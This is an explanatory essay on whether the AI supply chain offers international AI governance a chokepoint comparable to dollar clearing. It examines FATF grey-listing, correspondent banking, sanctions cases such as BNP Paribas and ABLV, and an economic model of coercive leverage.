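# Does AI offer a chokepoint comparable to dollar clearing and correspondent banking?

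## Why AI governance looks to the financial system for a lever

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal power over any state, and it cannot fine a government or give orders to a bank. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Governments change their laws to satisfy it anyway. By October 2024 FATF had publicly named 112 countries and jurisdictions for weak controls, and 85 of them had since made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

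That record attracts people who want international rules for artificial intelligence. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. They want to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards, as Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reported. Enforcing standards is harder than setting them. A treaty with penalties needs ratification by the states it might penalise, so a body that gets compliance without such a treaty is an appealing model.

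Much of the enforcing power in finance comes from the dollar. Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts and payment systems in the United States, a process called dollar clearing. A foreign bank without direct access needs a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank that can make the payments for it. A bank that loses its correspondent accounts has trouble replacing them quickly, which makes dollar clearing a chokepoint. A chokepoint is an input or service that one state or close coalition (the controller) can withhold from a state or firm it wants to influence (the target). It has no good short-term substitute, and its loss hurts the target far more than the controller. Proposals to copy FATF for AI tend to assume that AI has a chokepoint too.

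### How FATF works

In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, Zerden (2022) recounts how the G7 governments created FATF in 1989, with 16 members, to go after drug money. FATF published 40 recommendations a year later and has since widened them to cover terrorism and weapons proliferation. A country that follows them criminalizes money laundering, requires its banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and ensures that investigators can find out who really owns a company.

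FATF's members commit to these standards and to "mutual evaluations", in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws and publish the grades. The examiners grade the content of the laws and, separately, 11 outcomes that measure whether the laws work. Nine regional bodies do the same for countries outside FATF, so the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026).

FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* sets out the thresholds at which poor ratings bring a country under review, such as 20 or more legal compliance ratings in the bottom two grades, or a low level of effectiveness on six or more of the 11 outcomes. The country then normally has a year to fix the problems before FATF may name it publicly. Under criteria that FATF (2024) announced for the new round of evaluations, it gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries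 with financial sectors above $10 billion. It mostly leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

FATF publishes two lists. The grey list holds jurisdictions that have promised reform at a high political level and agreed to an action plan with deadlines. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June, ranging from Haiti and South Sudan to Kuwait and Monaco. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The black list holds Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF asks all countries to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and transactions) for Myanmar.

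In its June statement on the grey list, FATF (2026) did not call for enhanced due diligence on the listed countries, and it added that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers. Foreign banks still treat the list as a warning, and less money flows in. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), by two economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates the size of the drop. Countries are listed because their controls are weak, and weak controls may put off investors even without a listing. The study therefore compares each country's flows with an estimate of what they would have been without the listing, and also looks for a sudden break at the date of publication. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. After a country came off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss was recovered.

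Studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), also found a large fall in inflows, but several studies using annual data found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this partly to data too coarse to capture the moment of listing, and partly to banks pulling back while the evaluation is still under way. In their own results, the damage is concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries very open to trade and foreign capital.

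A listing therefore costs such a country money, and local banks will be the first to complain to the finance minister. Morse's case studies of Thailand and the Philippines, as Zerden summarises them, describe domestic banks that faced extra scrutiny and higher costs abroad and pressed their governments to pass the laws FATF wanted. The finance ministry has nobody to bargain with over the damage, because FATF never ordered it. FATF itself says its public warnings push countries to reform "in order to maintain their position in the global economy".

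FATF itself judges whether a country has reformed, and it looks for better laws and more prosecutions, which don't necessarily reduce money laundering. Neither Morse nor the two economists measured whether laundering fell. FATF's pressure also cannot give a government the capacity to carry out reforms. Haiti committed to its plan in June 2021 and had missed every deadline in it by June 2026. Even so, getting dozens of reluctant governments to pass technical legislation would be a large gain for a would-be AI regulator.

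### The case for copying it

Shlomit Wagman once chaired FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Her *Fortune* commentary, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), begins with a collective action problem. AI companies have safety policies, but each sets its own thresholds, and a company that slows down simply loses ground to any rival that doesn't. Governments face the same problem, because none can credibly restrain its own companies unless China and every other major AI power make a comparable commitment.

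Wagman thinks it is a mistake to model AI governance on nuclear arms control, as people usually do. Nuclear weapons came out of state programmes, with facilities inspectors could identify and tests they could verify, whereas private firms develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Banking looks more like AI in this respect, because banks compete hard across borders, are connected in real time, and cannot individually contain the risk that criminals and terrorists pose to all of them. FATF responded to that risk by combining shared norms with operational standards, duties for both governments and firms, expert review and real consequences, without decades of treaty ratification.

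Her design for AI follows the same plan. Governments would first agree on high-level norms about risks that everyone already recognises. They would then turn these into criteria based on real-world results, since technical rules would be out of date within months. Independent panels drawn from the public and private sectors would judge whether companies and states meet the criteria. These judgements must have consequences: "compliance unlocks trust, market access, and cooperation; non-compliance carries escalating costs". She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but not sufficient, and looks to a broader coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure.

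Most of this is persuasive as an explanation of why FATF works better than a voluntary code. The contrast with nuclear weapons is less convincing, because nuclear control has always relied on more than inspection. It also depends on the fact that few states can enrich uranium and that suppliers agree to withhold the means. Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips in very large buildings, which makes it more like enriching uranium than moving money between accounts. If AI has a lever at all, it may lie in the physical side of the industry, which the financial analogy leaves out.

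The larger gap is that Wagman names market access and cooperation as rewards but does not show which input a defiant country would lose, or why losing it would hurt enough to make the country change its laws. Other proposals have a similar problem. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank SCSP, would add peer review of national regulators and expects firms to withdraw, or investment to slow, where a country fails. It cites the effect of grey-listing on foreign investment in Pakistan. But investors avoid a grey-listed country because its banks may become hard to deal with, and it is not obvious that a poor grade for AI regulation would deter them in the same way. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, recommends FATF as a pattern for the G7's work on AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) are more specific about the penalty. Under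 their scheme for certifying jurisdictions, states would restrict exports of AI inputs to those that fail.

Part of the difficulty is that the literature tends to treat institutions and levers separately. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, treats export controls on the chip supply chain as an example of a different approach, in which one country's rules take effect abroad without any international body. FATF combines the two. Its members decide by consensus, and Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies among the countries they have grey-listed. The list therefore does not look like a US tool, even though much of its force comes from the dollar. That combination is hard to reproduce. The European Commission tried to run a similar list in 2019 and failed, despite the size of the European market.

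### What there is to withhold

An AI model depends on a long chain of suppliers, starting with chipmakers, and someone seeking to control AI could try to interrupt that chain at several points. Companies such as Nvidia, in California, design the processors, but other companies manufacture them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which the finest patterns require. The processors also need very fast memory packed close beside them, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

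The finished chips go into data centres, often tens of thousands at a time. Some owners use the chips themselves, and others rent them out over the internet, a business in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest firms outside China. A customer in Nairobi can use chips in Oregon without the chips crossing a border. Because of this remote access, a government can control where chips are shipped without controlling who uses them. The processing capacity that chips provide is usually called compute.

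Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well and performs the tasks its developers want. Training a leading model takes a huge concentration of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute per request, but the total grows with the number of users.

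Some developers keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud provider's and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The seller can close an account at any time. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The United Arab Emirates did this in 2023 with Falcon 40B, an early sign that states outside the United States and China could produce their own models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open weights without permission, and no one can recall the copies.

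Customers are at the far end of the chain. A government whose country has enough of them can bar a foreign developer from selling there, which is the closest equivalent to Wagman's "market access". This threatens countries that have AI products to export but has little effect on those that only buy AI.

### Denial and coercion

Even if the United States and its allies can withhold an input to AI, its value as a lever depends on whether they want denial or coercion. Denial means withholding the input to weaken the target, while coercion means threatening to withhold it so that the target changes its policy. A chip embargo could serve either purpose, but a government that wants denial should cut supply early and keep it cut, whatever the target promises. Coercion requires a demand the target can meet, a threat it believes, and a believable promise that compliance will keep or restore access.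 A government that expects to lose its chips anyway has no reason to change its policy and good reason to build a substitute.

FATF uses the grey list to coerce countries, but it also promises to remove them once they fix the problems it identifies. Bulgaria committed to reforms in October 2023 and received a numbered list of things to fix, from supervision of currency exchanges to its register of company owners. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for an on-site assessment to check, and in October Bulgaria came off the list. Even here the promise is imperfect, since FATF can remove a country from the list but cannot make banks return, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that much of the lost money stays away.

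The best-known AI export controls were designed to deny access to technology rather than to change a government's policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them, citing their military uses. The rules gave China no action plan for regaining access. Most AI export controls have also aimed at denial, so their record is little evidence of whether the same inputs could be used to induce a government to license its AI developers or admit inspectors.

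The two aims also conflict. Leverage depends on what a target would lose if it were cut off, so a target that has already lost access has little more to fear. Iran and North Korea are almost permanently on FATF's black list, as Zerden observes, and after decades of financial isolation, outsiders have few threats left to make against them. A controller that has already denied chips to the country it most wants to influence may likewise have little leverage left over it. For other countries, a list of states with poor AI safeguards would carry weight only if its backers could say what a listed country would lose and who could take it away.

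## How the dollar system turns a listing into pressure

A company in Ghana buys irrigation pumps worth $200,000 from a manufacturer in India. Neither firm is American, and the pumps never pass through the United States. The two firms still settle in dollars, because the Indian manufacturer has little use for Ghanaian cedis and can spend dollars almost anywhere.

The importer pays its bank in Accra. That bank keeps dollars in a correspondent account at a large New York bank, and the manufacturer's bank in India has an account at another. The Accra bank sends its instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own through a Belgian cooperative and that moves no money itself. The first New York bank deducts $200,000 from the Accra bank's balance and pays the second, which adds the sum to the Indian bank's balance, and the Indian bank credits the manufacturer. If both foreign banks used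 the same New York bank, it would move the money between two accounts on its own books. A small Ghanaian bank may have no New York account and instead go through a larger bank in London or Johannesburg that has one.

Money moves between the two New York banks over one of two systems. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire for institutions that hold accounts with it. Each Fedwire transfer is "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed", according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Fedwire Funds Services*. CHIPS is a private network run by a bank-owned company, and it offsets payments against each other so that its members need less cash. Only 42 institutions take part in CHIPS directly, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics*. They sent each other an average of $2.01 trillion per business day in 2025, and $2.21 trillion in the first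 months of 2026. Federal Reserve Financial Services' 2025 figure for Fedwire is more than $4.7 trillion a day. Both totals include payments between Americans, so they overstate how much business from the rest of the world passes through New York.

The currency markets give a better idea of how widely foreigners depend on the dollar. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, surveys those markets every three years. In April 2025 they turned over $9.6 trillion a day, and the dollar was on one side of 89 percent of all trades, according to the BIS's *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025). (Each trade involves two currencies, so the shares of all currencies add up to 200 percent.) To exchange cedis for rupees, dealers almost always sell the cedis for dollars and then the dollars for rupees, so the transaction involves dollars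 even when neither party asked for them.

US law applies to the payment through the New York banks, which must obey American sanctions and money-laundering rules whoever the ultimate customer is. A foreign bank that sends them a forbidden payment can be prosecuted in American courts, as can anyone who helped. The sale of pumps therefore depends on the US government allowing it, even though the payment is that government's only connection to the sale.

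### Why banks police their own clients

American officials could not inspect hundreds of thousands of payments a day themselves. They rely on banks to do it, and penalise the ones that don't.

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, processed billions of dollars between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. The Associated Press reported that France had no embargo on Cuba, but that the payments went through the bank's New York office. In 2014 BNP pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions. It forfeited more than $8.8 billion and paid a further $140 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*.

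*BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion* reports that, besides the financial penalty, New York State's financial regulator required the bank to dismiss its group chief operating officer and suspend dollar clearing through its New York branch for a year. The suspension covered only the business lines involved in the offences. A complete ban would have threatened the survival of a bank that much of Europe depended on, and American regulators did not want to cause a financial crisis. Whoever controls a chokepoint may be unwilling to cut off the largest targets completely, even with the legal power to do so, because the wider damage would be too great.

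Smaller banks have less protection. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, lets the US Treasury declare a foreign bank to be "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then prohibit American banks from holding correspondent accounts for it, a step known as special measure five. Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Imposes Section 311 Fifth Special Measure on Latvian Bank ABLV* (2018) explains that foreign banks must also stop giving the target an indirect route into the United States. The target therefore cannot get around the order by moving its business to a friendly bank in London.

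ABLV, a bank in Riga, Latvia, shows how quickly this works. In February 2018 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, published its *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018), which accused ABLV's managers of building the business on money laundering. According to the law firm Post & Schell, most of the bank's clients were shell companies from outside Latvia with hidden owners, and some had made payments connected with North Korea's ballistic missiles. The proposed ban on accounts would take effect only after a public comment period, which ran until 17 April, and a final rule.

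The proposed ban destroyed ABLV without ever taking effect. Depositors withdrew their money, other banks stopped dealing with it, and within two weeks the European Central Bank had found that it was failing or likely to fail. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says ABLV Bank No Longer of Primary Money Laundering Concern* recounts that ABLV later lost its licence. FinCEN never issued a final rule, and it eventually withdrew the proposal because there was no longer a bank to apply it to.

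The American accusations had some basis. Latvian prosecutors later charged eight people, including senior managers and shareholders, over the laundering of €2.1 billion, according to the Latvian Ministry of Finance, and the court has yet to reach a verdict. But the bank collapsed because of an allegation that no one had yet tested. This makes the threat powerful and also hard to use in a limited way.

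BNP's offence depended on payments that passed through New York. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when no American is involved, usually by cutting them off from the US market or financial system. In 2012 the Treasury barred American banks from holding accounts for Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank that had served Iranian banks. Kunlun had little dollar business to lose, and for years afterwards it remained an important channel for payments between China and Iran. In December 2023 the United States threatened the same penalty against foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China, which had more to lose than Kunlun, began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including many that were legal.

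### What changes when FATF lists a country

Suppose FATF put Ghana back on its grey list. Nobody would order the New York bank to close the Accra bank's account. But the New York bank must know its customers and look harder at the riskier ones, and nobody has told it exactly how to measure risk. FATF's list is easy to include in a risk assessment and to show a regulator afterwards.

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that after a listing, bank staff typically ask more questions about payments from the listed country, which makes the payments slower and more expensive, and some banks close accounts. Checking a small foreign bank properly can cost more than the account earns, and the possible fine is far larger than the fees. Closing the account is then the sensible decision, even if the Ghanaian bank has done nothing wrong.

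Banks were already retreating from correspondent business before most of the current listings. *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (Morse 2019) cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 75 percent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from some correspondent relationships. Small countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific suffered most because they had few banks to begin with. FATF listings cannot explain all of this, since banks were also responding to fines and tighter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

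Lost accounts hurt exporters as well as banks. A seller who doesn't trust a distant buyer to pay may ask for a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the goods arrive as agreed. Banks need relationships with each other to arrange this kind of finance, which they provide for about a third of world trade. Morse estimated that a year after listing, a country's exports were 53 percent lower than those of unlisted countries in the same region. This is far too large to accept at face value, because a typical listing does not prohibit trade. Morse's finding that only countries where contracts were hard to enforce lost exports is more believable, because exporters there most need a bank's guarantee.

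The severity of the threat seems to matter too. When FATF first grey-listed the Philippines, foreign banks' lending to the country hardly changed, Morse said in the talk. It fell sharply once FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious list. Filipino workers abroad send home a great deal of money, and the companies that transfer it became important supporters of reform.

### Do markets explain FATF's influence?

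Morse's main statistical study, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), tests this account by examining first whether listed countries changed their laws faster than others, and then whether banks moved money away from the listed countries.

The first test concerns laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. FATF listed 57 jurisdictions between February 2010 and June 2016. Among countries without an adequate law, Morse compared the rates at which listed and unlisted ones passed one. The comparison allows for differences such as availability of credit, government capacity, democracy, the risk of terrorism, and whether a country's FATF ratings were poor enough to make it eligible for listing. Across the versions in the article's *Appendix*, the rate was roughly six to ten times higher for listed countries. After five years, nearly all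 listed countries had passed such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, moved more slowly than some much poorer listed countries.

Listing also had a larger effect in countries whose banks did more cross-border business. This is consistent with governments responding to financial pressure, since those countries had more to lose.

The comparison has weaknesses. The estimate combines the effect of financial pressure with that of everything else that comes with a listing, including the action plan and often technical help. Morse also matched 12 listed countries with 12 similar unlisted ones, which made the two groups more alike in democracy and terrorism risk but less alike in private credit and government capacity. Still, it is hard to attribute an effect this large to these weaknesses alone, and nobody in the debate seriously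 disputes that listed countries pass laws faster.

The dispute is over the second test. Morse used quarterly BIS data from 2010 to 2015 on banks' cross-border liabilities, mainly deposits and debts. The study compared each country with itself at different times, and these liabilities were about 14 percent lower while the country was on the list. As a check, Morse treated the listings of 2010 to 2012 as if they had happened several years earlier, and found no fall in that earlier period. This makes it less likely that FATF had picked countries that were already losing business.

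Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis and found that it used only 656 of 3,288 observations and 10 of 47 listed countries. The model controlled for inflation, debt, interest rates and other economic conditions. Many poorer countries do not publish all of these figures every quarter, and the software drops any quarter with a gap. Some of those ten countries had no usable quarter off the list to compare with their listed quarters.

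Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the economic controls while keeping the same ten listed countries. The estimated fall hardly changed, which suggests that the controls had little influence on the result. They then ran the same simple comparison on all 47 listed countries and 88 that had never been listed. The fall shrank to about 3 percent, and they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly.

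These results are strong evidence against the claim that listing normally causes a 14 percent fall, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. The reported margins of error for the larger sample allow for a loss of up to about 6 percent in bank liabilities. For shares and bonds, anything from a 25 percent fall to a 17 percent rise would fit the data. The losses that Lagarda and Verastegui found don't necessarily contradict this, because the average across all listed countries can easily be near zero even if some of them suffer real damage.

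If markets often do little, the speed of the legal reforms needs another explanation, and Case-Ruchala and Nance consider several. Investors might keep their existing investments but make fewer new ones, although the data show no sign of stagnation either. The lists may once have worked, and governments may not have noticed that they no longer do. Banks may also have better information now. Compliance officers told the researchers that they screen clients against many lists, and specialist companies sell them records on individual people and firms, which are far more detailed than a verdict on a whole country. Some banks seem to include FATF's list mainly to show regulators that they have included it.

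The most directly supported explanation is that finance ministries believe a listing will hurt them. A German finance ministry official insisted that fear of financial harm made the lists essential. When asked for an example of the harm, the official answered, "It's simply believed."

A list of countries with poor AI safeguards might therefore change policy without anyone withholding anything, as long as governments expected to suffer. Respected expert reviews and contact between officials might also account for much of the effect that people credit to the dollar. But finance ministers have reason to expect harm, since they have seen ABLV collapse and their own banks tell them what losing a correspondent account would cost. Case-Ruchala and Nance question the effect of the lists, but not the effect of losing access to dollars. AI has no comparable history of firms collapsing because their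 government regulated it badly. A new list would have to create fear without such examples, and it could lose its influence as soon as a few listed countries found that nothing had happened to them.

### Three features to look for in AI

Every dollar payment has to be cleared, and the bank in Accra cannot store clearing for later use. Losing the account therefore hurts it the same day, and getting the account back helps just as quickly. Whoever controls the service can keep threatening to cut it off for as long as the target needs it. An advanced chip, by contrast, keeps working for years after delivery. Rented computing and paid access to a model are closer to dollar clearing, because the supplier can refuse the next request.

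The banks at the centre can also see who is using the system. Payment messages identify the sender and recipient, and prosecutors can examine the records later. But the banks don't see everything. BNP was suspected of hiding about $30 billion in transactions, according to Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.8B in Sanctions Probe Plea Deal*, and the investigation began with a whistleblower's tip. ABLV's shell companies hid their owners from everyone further along the payment chain. Still, a New York bank usually knows which foreign bank it is serving and in which country. An AI supplier would need to know at least that much about its customers to cut off the right ones.

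Private firms do most of the enforcing, at their own expense and risk. Morse put the yearly cost of compliance for financial institutions in the United States and Canada at $31 billion to $32 billion. Fines for weak controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. A bank may lose billions by wrongly accepting a criminal but only some fees by wrongly refusing a Ghanaian customer, so banks refuse too many people. The resulting pressure is greater than governments asked for, and they can't easily remove it. Many companies still refused to return to Iran after the United States eased sanctions. Some cloud firms already check their customers, but a comparable system in AI would need penalties large enough to make them turn away profitable customers because of where those customers come from.

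### Ways around the dollar

Governments that fear the dollar system have been trying to build alternatives to it. In 2015 China opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles renminbi payments between participating banks, so two firms that agree to use renminbi need no account in New York. Many of the banks still send their instructions over SWIFT. The currency itself is a harder problem, because China restricts the movement of capital in and out of the country, and an exporter paid in renminbi has fewer places to spend or invest it than one paid in dollars.

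The renminbi's share of currency trades had risen to 8.5 percent by April 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The dollar's share also rose, from 88.4 percent in 2022 to 89.2 percent (Starr 2025). These figures are a poor measure of how well a sanctioned country can cope, because it only needs another way to pay for essential goods, not a worldwide replacement for the dollar.

A project called mBridge would remove the correspondent banks. Central banks issue digital versions of their own currencies on a shared ledger, where commercial banks exchange them directly. The BIS developed it with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, then left the project to them in 2024. It could settle a payment between Thailand and the Emirates without any American bank seeing it. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold more baht or dirhams afterwards,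 and CIPS has the same problem with the renminbi.

Stablecoins avoid that difficulty. These are digital tokens that hold a fixed value, nearly always one dollar, and people can send them to each other without a bank, so they can keep using the dollar without needing a correspondent account. The company that issues a token can usually freeze it, as Tether, the largest issuer, did in March 2025 with tokens held by the Russian exchange Garantex. But somebody has to identify the right holder first, and the tokens can change hands many times in the meantime. Governments have not agreed on how to regulate stablecoins, and Morse noted that many have no rules at all. For modest sums, stablecoins are probably the most serious gap in the system, but a company that wants to turn millions of dollars in tokens into ordinary money still needs a bank willing to take them.

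Russia had the longest time to prepare. After the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, it built its own payment messaging system and card network, and moved much of its central bank's reserves out of dollars and into gold, euros and renminbi. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of those reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT. The freeze covered euros as well as dollars because Europe had joined the sanctions. Western governments could not reach the gold and renminbi, and Russians could still use their cards at home. Morse thinks the cut-off raised the cost of the war more than ordinary sanctions would have, but it did not stop the war.

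Russia then moved much of its trade with China into renminbi, which put that trade only partly beyond American control. A renminbi payment over CIPS does not pass through New York, but the Chinese bank that handles it usually has other customers who need dollars, and the bank will not risk losing their business for a Russian importer.

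## How to measure a chokepoint

The US government can use the New York banks that clear dollar payments to find out who is paying whom and to stop payments. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) calls the ability to watch the "panopticon effect" and the ability to exclude the "chokepoint effect".

Both effects need a hub, a point in a network through which most of the traffic passes. Hubs usually form without government planning, because newcomers prefer to join where most others already are. In the 1970s a New York bank, now Citibank, hoped to sell its own payment messaging system to the rest of the industry. Its European and American rivals were afraid of depending on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT together and put the headquarters near Brussels, away from the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000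 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Governments could later use this hub against some of the banks that had built it.

A government needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners. Farrell and Newman show why both matter by comparing SWIFT with the internet. The United States and its European allies could together make SWIFT hand over records and disconnect banks. Much of the world's internet traffic and data also passes through American companies, and US agencies had legal means to demand information from them. But the United States had no comparable domestic institutions for making those companies cut off another country. A country might likewise host every important AI company and still lack the legal power to make them drop a foreign customer.

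Whoever controls a hub can cut a target off from everyone else in the network, including firms in countries that have no dispute with the target. This power differs from that of a large market, which a government uses by keeping foreign sellers out, and from that of being another country's only supplier of a product.

### Three tests

Farrell and Newman's theory helps identify possible chokepoints, but a government also needs to know whether a chokepoint is strong enough to use. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) proposes testing whether the controller has a near-monopoly, whether the target has no short-term substitute, and whether using the chokepoint would harm the target far more than the controller.

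Much apparent leverage fails the near-monopoly test. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it buys only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to nearly 90 percent of the world market. A true chokepoint reverses these proportions, leaving an excluded country with only a small share of the market. In 2025 American tariffs sharply reduced what Brazil and China sold to the United States, yet both countries set records for total exports.

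Medical masks passed that test and failed the next one. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When China kept its masks at home, American shops ran out, and health officials discouraged the public from wearing masks to save them for doctors and nurses. But masks are simple to make. By the summer there were enough for state and local governments to require them, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman therefore calls masks a false chokepoint. The shortage was still serious for several months, so the result of this test depends on how long the controller needs the pressure to last. A threat to withhold masks might have won a quick concession in early 2020, but it could not have kept a government to a new policy for years.

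Canada illustrates the third test. It sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot redirect its pipelines, but American refineries, power grids and car factories also depend on Canadian supplies. One economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff would cost about $700 per American household. The Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff Canada actually faced was 3.1 percent.

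How a state closes a chokepoint can also change how the harm is divided between itself and others. In 2026 Iran attacked a small number of ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles, which frightened off tankers from other Gulf states while Iran's own tankers sailed through. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait, because its own oil leaves that way.

These tests eliminate weak candidates well, but they don't show how to weigh one strength against another. A controller with 75 percent of a hard-to-replace input might have more leverage than one with 95 percent of an easily replaced input, so comparing them requires some arithmetic.

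### Calculating what a target would lose

Past sanctions are a poor guide to leverage, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. Economists can instead estimate what a target would lose if the chokepoint's controller carried out its threat. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a controller that threatens to withhold every input it supplies to a foreign firm unless the firm meets a demand. The firm will accept any demand that costs it less than the profit it would lose without those inputs, so that lost profit is the most the controller can ask for.

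They measure this gap as the natural logarithm of profits with the inputs minus the logarithm of profits without them. For small losses the result is close to a percentage, so leverage of 0.05 means the firm would lose about 5 percent of its profits. For larger losses the percentage is somewhat lower than 100 times the leverage, so leverage of 0.31 means a loss of about 26 percent.

In the version that they apply to trade data, each input contributes this much to the controller's leverage:

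β/(1−β) × Ω × 1/(1−ς) × ln[1 − F + F × (1−ω)^((ς−1)/(σ−1))]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- β (beta) measures how far output rises when a firm buys more of all its inputs. At β = 0.8, a firm that doubles its inputs gets about 74 percent more output. It spends 80 percent of its revenue on inputs and keeps 20 percent as profit.
- Ω (capital omega) is the share of the firm's spending that goes on this input.
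- F is the share of that spending that goes to foreign suppliers. (Clayton and colleagues use a longer symbol.)
- ω (small omega) is the controller's share of the foreign supply that the target buys.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about σ percent relative to the other. A high σ means that suppliers are easy to replace.
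- ς (another form of sigma) is the same measure for replacing foreign supplies with domestic ones.

The formula is much simpler for a country that buys the input wholly abroad. F is then 1, so the square bracket contains only (1−ω) raised to a power. The logarithm turns that power into a multiplier, which gives (ς−1)/(σ−1) × ln(1−ω). Multiplying by 1/(1−ς) cancels ς and leaves a minus sign, and −ln(1−ω) is the same as ln(1/(1−ω)). The result is:

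leverage = [β/(1−β)] × Ω × ln(1/(1−ω)) / (σ−1)

It makes sense that ς disappears, since there is no domestic supplier to turn to.

Suppose that firms in such a country spend 2 percent of their input budget on a foreign service, and that β is 0.8. Clayton and colleagues use σ = 1.78 for finance, which combines earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. They use σ = 6 for all other goods and services. The table gives the resulting leverage.

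| Controller's share of supply (ω) | Hard to replace, like finance (σ = 1.78) | Easier to replace, like most goods (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 85% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.05 |

In the model, an input that makes up 2 percent of firms' costs can do this much damage for two reasons. First, when a controller with 95 percent of a finance-like service withdraws it, the cost of getting equivalent service from the remaining suppliers rises about 47-fold, which makes it almost unobtainable in practice. Firms use less of it, but their overall costs still rise by about 8 percent. Second, firms were keeping only a fifth of their revenue as profit, so each 1 percent rise in costs reduces profits by roughly 4 percent (the β/(1−β) in the formula). With σ at 6, the same withdrawal raises the cost of the input by only 82 percent and overall costs by just over 1 percent.

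### Why the last ten points matter most

A controller's leverage over a finance-like service depends on how much supply remains available to the target outside its control. Each time that remainder halves, leverage rises by the same amount, about 0.07 in this example. Raising the controller's share from 75 to 85 percent cuts the remainder from 25 to 15 percent of the market and adds about 0.05 to leverage. Raising it from 85 to 95 percent cuts the remainder by two-thirds, to 5 percent, and adds 0.11, more than twice as much.

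The same arithmetic means that a controller loses power quickly once its monopoly starts to erode. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, argues that a Chinese alternative would damage American power disproportionately as it grew from 1 to 10 percent of the market, and less with each further gain. According to the article, this is why CIPS matters despite its small size, and why Russia roughly halved the US coalition's financial leverage by cutting its use of foreign finance and reducing the coalition's share of that finance from about 93 to 84 percent.

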